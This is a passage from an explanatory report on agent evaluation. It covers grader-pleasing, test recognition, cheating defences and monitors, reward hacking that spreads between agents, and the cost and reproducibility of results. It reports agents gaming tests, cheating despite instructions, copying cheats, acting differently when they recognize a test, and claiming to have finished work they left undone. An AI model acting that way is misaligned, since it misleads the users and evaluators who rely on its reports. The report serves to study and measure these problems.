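$R_1$ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and the other authority does not, and $R_2$ is how often it does so when their preferences are swapped. Positive values mean the model sides with the grader. For the promises in the table, the same formula gives about 0.7 for the early model and 4.2 for the late one. Over 14 programming evaluations, the average tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while the tendency to favor one authority over another changed little when neither was the grader.

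Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority, and on short programming tasks it identified the right authority each time. The main results still come from unreleased versions of one model, and the invented documents may have changed more than the intended belief. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader, but they don't show how strongly a finished product does so after safety training.

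### When a model recognizes the test

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $b_{\text{real}}$ of cases when it takes the situation to be real and in a share $b_{\text{test}}$ when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share $w$ of the test cases, the tester observes

$$b_{\text{observed}} = w\,b_{\text{test}} + (1-w)\,b_{\text{real}}$$

With $b_{\text{real}}$ at 10%, $b_{\text{test}}$ at 1% and $w$ at 60%, the observed rate is 4.6%, less than half the real one. A second model with the same $b_{\text{real}}$ and $b_{\text{test}}$ that recognizes only 20% of the cases would show 8.2%. The first would look safer only because it was better at spotting tests. This problem disappears if recognizing a test doesn't change a model's conduct, because $b_{\text{test}}$ then equals $b_{\text{real}}$, but the tester can't assume that.

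One response is to discard the attempts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, but this misses any suspicions it didn't write down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. In about 5% of the sampled episodes, this activity showed signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned one. The remaining attempts may also be unrepresentative, since the scenarios that seem most artificial often have the most extreme temptations.

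More realistic tests should reduce $w$, and some developers try to make tests more realistic by giving auditing models background material. If this changes the tested model's behaviour, that doesn't show that the new behaviour matches ordinary use. The model may also write down fewer suspicions that it is being tested, but its recognition of tests may not have fallen as much. The best check would be to compare its behaviour in the test with records of its real work on similar tasks.

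Other methods try to reduce the effect of a model recognizing that it is being tested, without making the test more realistic. In some of Anthropic's audits of Opus 4.6, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. Højmark and colleagues trained models to hold beliefs about the grader, because a model may recognize a preference stated in a prompt as contrived. In examples they selected, models did treat such a preference as a trap, and one sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

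### Defences and their limits

Testing in a held-out environment is the most direct defence against overfitting. It works only if the new environment removes the regularity the agent relies on, as moving the coin does in CoinRun. As in the ImageNet experiment, a lower score is evidence of overfitting only if the new environment is about as hard as the old one.

Withholding part of the grader takes less work. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) held back 30% of the test cases for each programming problem, up to ten, without telling the agents. The hidden cases improved detection of improper solutions only slightly, less than they had expected. An honest solution with a mistake can also fail hidden cases. Hidden cases can still correct the score, even where they can't identify cheating.

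A model that read the agents' work did better in the same study, at least in unambiguous cases. Such a monitor has to be very accurate when cheating is rare. If an agent cheats in 8 of 1,000 runs and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, it will raise about 10 false alarms, more than the number of real cases. People therefore have to check what it flags. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspection can be unreliable too. It instead builds known shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This gives dependable counts for the planted shortcuts but can't measure how often agents find others.

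Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't stop it. In Kouremetis' experiment, the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of attempts. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Clear rules also change what the test measures, because users seldom list prohibitions when they give an agent an ordinary job.

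Agents that can see each other's work can also copy each other's cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A tester who catches a cheat therefore also has to remove it from any record other agents can read, or later attempts will no longer be independent of it.

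AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. To its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but it acknowledges that the extra work delays them. In the worst case, cheating can make a result unusable. AISI gives the example of cheating that significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests advanced models.

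## What do interactive tests cost, and can their results be reproduced?

Most defences against overfitting and cheating make a test more expensive because they require extra environments, hidden checks or people to read transcripts. Interactive tests are expensive even without these defences, because a single attempt can take dozens of model calls. One attempt often isn't enough, since the same agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time.

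### What one score costs

If a tester gives an agent $n$ tasks and $k$ attempts at each, the cost is roughly

$$C = F + n\,k\,(u\,w\,p + h + s + g)$$

Here $u$ is the number of turns in an attempt, $w$ is the number of tokens the model processes per turn, and $p$ is the price per token. Each attempt also costs $h$ for hosting the environment, $s$ for the simulated user and $g$ for grading. Building and maintaining the test costs $F$.

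Tokens add up quickly because the model usually rereads the instructions, the tool descriptions and the whole conversation at every turn. If the instructions take 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000, ten turns use 155,000 tokens in total and twenty use 410,000. Doubling the turns therefore makes an attempt cost about 2.6 times as much. Providers often charge less for text that a model has just processed, which reduces the increase.

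*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 and used 2.5 billion tokens, an average of $1.84 and about 115,000 tokens per attempt. By comparison, a 500-token question with a 500-token answer would cost about 4.5 cents on Claude Opus 4.1, one of the more expensive models tested, at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written.

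Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the cost of running one model or agent through a whole test.

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (questions and answers, 2022) | 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
| τ-bench, airline part | 50 customer-service tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 programming tasks | $4 to $1,600 |
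| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | 165 research questions that require tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | 20 machine learning papers to replicate | About $9,500 |

HELM's highest total cost is higher than the agent tests', but HELM covers far more items. At the top of each range, one task costs $3.60 in *τ-bench*, $17 in GAIA and $32 in SWE-bench Verified Mini.

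The ranges are wide because cost depends on the model, the scaffold and the number of tokens the agent may use. Spending more doesn't reliably improve the score. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold succeeded on 40% of tasks for $1,577, while GPT-5 in another reached 42% for $171. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. Newer models still differ greatly in token use. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as Claude Fable 5 with half the tokens and at roughly 40% lower cost.

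Grading can cost more than running the agent. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate a paper, and a model grades the result against a long list of criteria. Each attempt costs about $400 in model fees. Grading it adds $66 with o3-mini, or about $830 with the larger o1. Hosting is also a large expense when agents have to train models. In MLE-Bench, an agent gets 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 machine learning competitions. Those 1,800 hours account for $2,700 of a total cost of about $5,500.

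Published cost totals seldom include setup and maintenance. Before Kapoor and colleagues wrote shared software for their nine benchmarks, setting up one could take a person a week. During their tests, OpenAI withdrew a setting from two of its models, which broke several scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues also found leaked test data in a *τ-bench* scaffold, so they discarded the results of runs they had already paid for.

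### More tasks or more runs?

Kapoor and colleagues spent a total of $40,000 on a single attempt at each task. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Whether the extra runs are worth the money depends on where the uncertainty in a score comes from.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, separate two sources of it. In simplified notation, the variance of an average score is

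$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{k}\right)$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task, and $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the result varies when the agent repeats the same task. For pass-or-fail tasks with an average success rate of $p$, the two add up to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at 60% success.

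If 0.14 of that lies between tasks and 0.10 within them, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is as follows.

| Design | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 500 | 4.0 points |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 3.7 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 2.2 points |

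Running each task five times costs five times as much as running it once and removes less than a fifth of the error. Spending the same money on new tasks removes more than half of it. The assumed split in variance is realistic. A rough calculation from Li and colleagues' results on their ThinkingBox-Bench test gives a variance of about 0.13 between tasks and 0.10 within them for GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus 5, it gives about 0.18 and 0.04, so repeating tasks would help even less.

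This reasoning treats the tasks as a sample from a larger pool. Repetition is more useful to a developer comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. If the new version were better by an equal amount on every task, the measured difference would have a standard error of about 4.5 points with one run of each version per task and 2.0 with five. Real changes help on some tasks and hurt on others, so the benefit of repetition lies between these two cases.

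### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also show how dependable an agent is, which extra tasks can't. Pass^k, the measure that *τ-bench* introduced, captures this, while pass@k requires only one success in $k$ attempts. If an agent makes $N$ attempts at each task and $c$ of them succeed, the standard estimate of pass@k is

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}\right]$$

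For $k = 1$, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. For larger $k$, they can differ. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight independent attempts at a task, but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight (0.9⁸). An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%.

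*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) cites, as an empirical finding, an agent that scored 97% on pass@3 and about 34% on pass^3. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would get exactly these scores (1 − 0.3³ and 0.7³), so they look more like a worked example than a measurement. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which narrows the gap between the two scores for a given average success rate.

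ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system that runs an agent, a simulated user and a set of business tools together, provides large-scale measurements. Its benchmark has 507 workflows from retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support and a consulting firm's support desk. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet hotel room. The agent says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

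To catch this, the test compares the final records with the expected ones, as *τ-bench* does. The agent passes the quiet-room task only if the request appears in the booking and the support ticket has the right resolution. In 30 of the 507 tasks, a model also answers narrow questions about the agent's last message, such as whether it warned the customer that the hotel can't guarantee the room.

Comparing the records matters because most failed attempts look successful. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed something, received no error from its last tool call and ended with a message that signalled completion.

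Each model attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 attempts. The table combines Li and colleagues' results with the cost estimates in Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times | Cost per success | Total cost per task passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 | $0.475 | $13.30 |
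| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 440 | 82 | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 | $0.242 | $20.68 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 | $0.177 | $24.36 |

GPT-6 Astra's average is 7 points below GPT-5.4's, but it passed every attempt on 103 more tasks. Kimi K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but could seldom repeat its success. That breadth is useful if a person reviews each result and can ask for another attempt. A company whose agent changes records without review would do better with Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5, which Microsoft tested later, also passed every attempt on 241 tasks, at $7.80 for each of those tasks instead of $13.30.

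The last column divides the cost of the whole experiment by the number of tasks passed in every run, so it depends on the number of runs and is not the price of completing a task reliably. Doubling the runs to 40 would double the total cost and could lower, but not raise, the number of tasks passed every time. The estimates leave out the simulated user, the grader and hosting. The agent alone cost about $870 for the full test with GPT-5.4 and $3,200 with Claude Opus 5.

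An agent can pass a task 20 times in a row and still fail the next time. If it fails 14% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing all 20 runs.

Readers also have to check how a report calculates pass^k. GPT-5.4's pass^20 is 128 / 507, or 25.2%, by *τ-bench*'s formula. Li and colleagues report 30.6% because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts then scores 0.95²⁰, or 36%, instead of zero. This method separates weak models better, but it overstates how often an agent will succeed on all 20 attempts.

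All of these measures assume that the attempts are independent, which a tester can't always be sure of. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues gave models five attempts at each of 164 short programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 returned exactly the same program all five times on 122 tasks, while no OpenAI model did so on more than 16. Li and colleagues could not confirm the settings for the Claude models. If software was returning stored answers, the five identical programs came from a single attempt.

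### What has to stay the same

To reproduce a score, another tester needs more than the list of tasks. At least seven things have to match:

- The exact model version. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap a model's weights without changing its name, and that a reseller may by default serve a compressed version under the original name.
- The scaffold, with its prompts and its rules for how much history the model sees.
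- The tools and their descriptions.
- The limits on turns, time and retries. ThinkingBox allows up to ten replies from the simulated user and retries certain failed requests to a model up to five times.
- The starting state of the environment. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count the layout of files and any stored data as part of the agent's input.
- The simulated user, since the choice of model for that role can move an agent's score by several points.
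- The grader, including the version of any judge model or software tests.

The same model can behave differently as a simulated user depending on which agent it talks to. ThinkingBox uses GPT-5.4 mini to play the user for every agent, and two other models checked its replies for unsupported claims. They flagged 24% of its replies in conversations with GPT-5.2 but only 0.4% in those with Qwen3.6 27B. People confirmed only about half of a sample of the flags, so the exact rates are doubtful, but the agent's questions evidently influence how well the simulated user keeps to its facts.

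Even a test's own makers may not get the same result twice. Microsoft's first ThinkingBox leaderboard gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 37.9%, but Li and colleagues' paper reports 32.1% for the same model on the same number of tasks and runs. With 20 runs of the same 507 tasks, chance would typically account for a difference of about a third of a point, so something else must have changed. Errors in a provider's service are one possible cause, because the paper counts them as failed attempts. GPT-5.4 scored 65.4% in both the leaderboard and the paper.

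Scores from different testers can differ by much more. Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard for version 2.1 lists GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold at 83.4%, with a margin of 2.2 points. The independent tester Vals AI lists the same model in Codex at 57.3%. Those runs took less than three and a half minutes per task, while many other models on Vals AI's list took 10 to 16 minutes, so Vals AI may have used a lower reasoning setting.

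Question-and-answer tests have this problem on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues reran four dated OpenAI models on HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks, with randomness set to the minimum. The new scores differed from the published ones by 0.6 to 4.9 points. In such a test, the model responds only once per task, whereas an agent that phrases one search differently may see other results and take a different path from then on.

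Live websites change in ways testers can't control, and redesigns broke some of OSWorld's browser tasks. Hugging Face reports that in Kapoor and colleagues' runs, about 40% of attempts at AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, ran into errors in the environment. The share was about the same for CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code behind scientific papers, so live sites aren't the only source of errors.

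Results are hardest to reproduce when a provider retires a commercial model, because nobody outside the company can rerun it, however carefully the original testers recorded their settings. The loss is greater if the retired model simulated the user or graded the attempts, because every later score then comes from a different test. Testers can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it themselves, so open-weight models are a safer choice for the simulated user and the grader if the test is meant to last, even when a commercial model does the job slightly better.

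### The same model in a different scaffold

Leaderboards often combine results from several scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold can affect a model's score. In the official results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. The two models are almost level when each runs in its own company's scaffold, but Claude Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points in the shared one. That lead is within the margin of error, so these results don't show which model is better.

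Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far such rankings can be trusted. They used 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which by then covered 54 models (counting each reasoning setting separately) and 13 scaffolds. Their reliability measure for a ranking of models runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model, task}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model, scaffold}}}{a} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{n\,a}}$$

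$V_{\text{model}}$ represents differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds. $V_{\text{model, task}}$ represents the advantage some models have on particular tasks, and $V_{\text{model, scaffold}}$ represents the advantage some models have in particular scaffolds. $n$ is the number of tasks and $a$ is the number of scaffolds.

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by $n$. If $V_{\text{model, scaffold}}$ is as large as $V_{\text{model}}$ and the testers use two scaffolds, reliability can't rise above 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, even with unlimited tasks. On the nine real benchmarks, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. For Online Mind2Web, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

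Hardy and colleagues found that reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 when they ranked complete combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 when they ranked the models alone. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide for buying a finished agent but a poor one for judging which model is better.

They also estimated how well rankings from different scaffolds match on the same tasks. The estimate was 0.852 for CORE-Bench and 0.151 for Online Mind2Web. Most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so individual estimates are very uncertain. For Online Mind2Web, the plausible range is almost 0 to 0.58.

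The obvious response is to test every model in several scaffolds, but this multiplies the cost. The scaffold also affects the cost of each attempt. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 comparison in which costs for identical tasks differed 33-fold between configurations.

### Fresh tasks against repeatable ones

Fresh tasks limit contamination, while fixed ones allow anyone to repeat a measurement. No design gives both in full.

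Scores can change so much between versions of a test that a score means little without the version number. Grok 4.5 scored 79.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 17.8% on version 3.0, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 74.6% to 14.6%.

Organizers can compromise by freezing a version of the test for a fixed period, such as a year. All scores on that version are then comparable, and the public tasks have limited time to enter training data. At the end of the year, the organizers replace the tasks and use anchor tasks or older models to make scores on the two versions comparable. Models trained late in the year may still have seen the tasks, so the earliest scores on each version are the least likely to be affected.

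A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, so that the program behaves the same way on another computer. ThinkingBox similarly gives every attempt newly started tools and the same initial records, so one attempt can't affect another. Containers work well for grading. When Li and colleagues regraded 3,280 saved programs in a new software image, every verdict stayed the same. But containers can't preserve a commercial model or a live website.

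Published logs let other researchers check a result without paying to run the test again. Kapoor and colleagues released all their logs. They read some of them and found agents that had searched online for a benchmark's answers and agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. Anyone can also apply a new grader to the same attempts. But old logs can't show how a different agent would have behaved, and publishing them may put worked solutions into the next model's training data.

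Sharing also requires a common format. The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever*, presented by Hugging Face, defines one and includes converters for the logs of several popular testing tools. A common format makes omissions, such as an unnamed scaffold, easier to spot, but it can't recover settings that nobody recorded.

Wattamwar and colleagues propose a standard for an earlier stage, when the test is running. With their Evaluation Context Protocol, an agent reports its visible output, its tool calls and some information for auditors through one small interface, so developers can run the same checks on agents built with different software. A first version works with four popular toolkits. Wattamwar and colleagues describe it as work in progress and leave it to future research to show whether it helps. The protocol also relies on what the agent's own software reports, so a tester would still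 need to inspect the environment to confirm that a booking exists.

Xuan and colleagues also argue for reporting standards, since interactive tests differ in what they record and how they turn it into a score. Law provides little help so far. El Filali and Bedar note that the European Union's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but doesn't define them. The risk framework of the US standards agency NIST calls for documented tests and metrics, but doesn't specify the details either. Two companies could therefore both comply and still publish scores that can't be compared.

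### How far a test can shrink

Smaller tests would leave money for repeated runs and extra scaffolds. Shrinking a test works very well for question-and-answer benchmarks. Hugging Face recounts research that cut the computing needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Another project reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

Agent tests can be shortened much less. The best general method that Hugging Face found keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. This preserves the ranking with 2 to 3.5 times fewer tasks, even when the scaffolds change or newer agents arrive. But each remaining task still requires a long attempt with a partly random result, so a handful can't replace the whole set.

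Choosing tasks from several benchmarks saves more. Hardy and colleagues project that the same number of tasks would have a reliability of 0.44 if drawn from one benchmark and 0.75 if drawn from nine. Using about 14 tasks from each of the nine would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

A reliability of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84 between the measured scores and the lasting differences between models. That is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank close competitors. Even with all the data, the probability that one model is really better than its neighbour in the ranking was often close to one half. The savings are projections from a statistical model of the existing results, although Hardy and colleagues found the same diminishing returns when they repeatedly sampled smaller sets of tasks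 from the data.

Their estimates of the models' general ability did carry over to other tests. They compared the resulting ranking with four benchmarks left out of the analysis, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement averaged 0.79, against 0.46 when models were ranked by a simple average of the nine scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

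A subset of tasks chosen to preserve a ranking is a poor guide to an agent's dependability. The filter for medium difficulty removes the tasks that nearly every agent passes, and these may be the routine jobs that a company wants to delegate. An agent that fails one such job in 50 has a 36% chance of getting through 50 independent attempts without a failure. It takes about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
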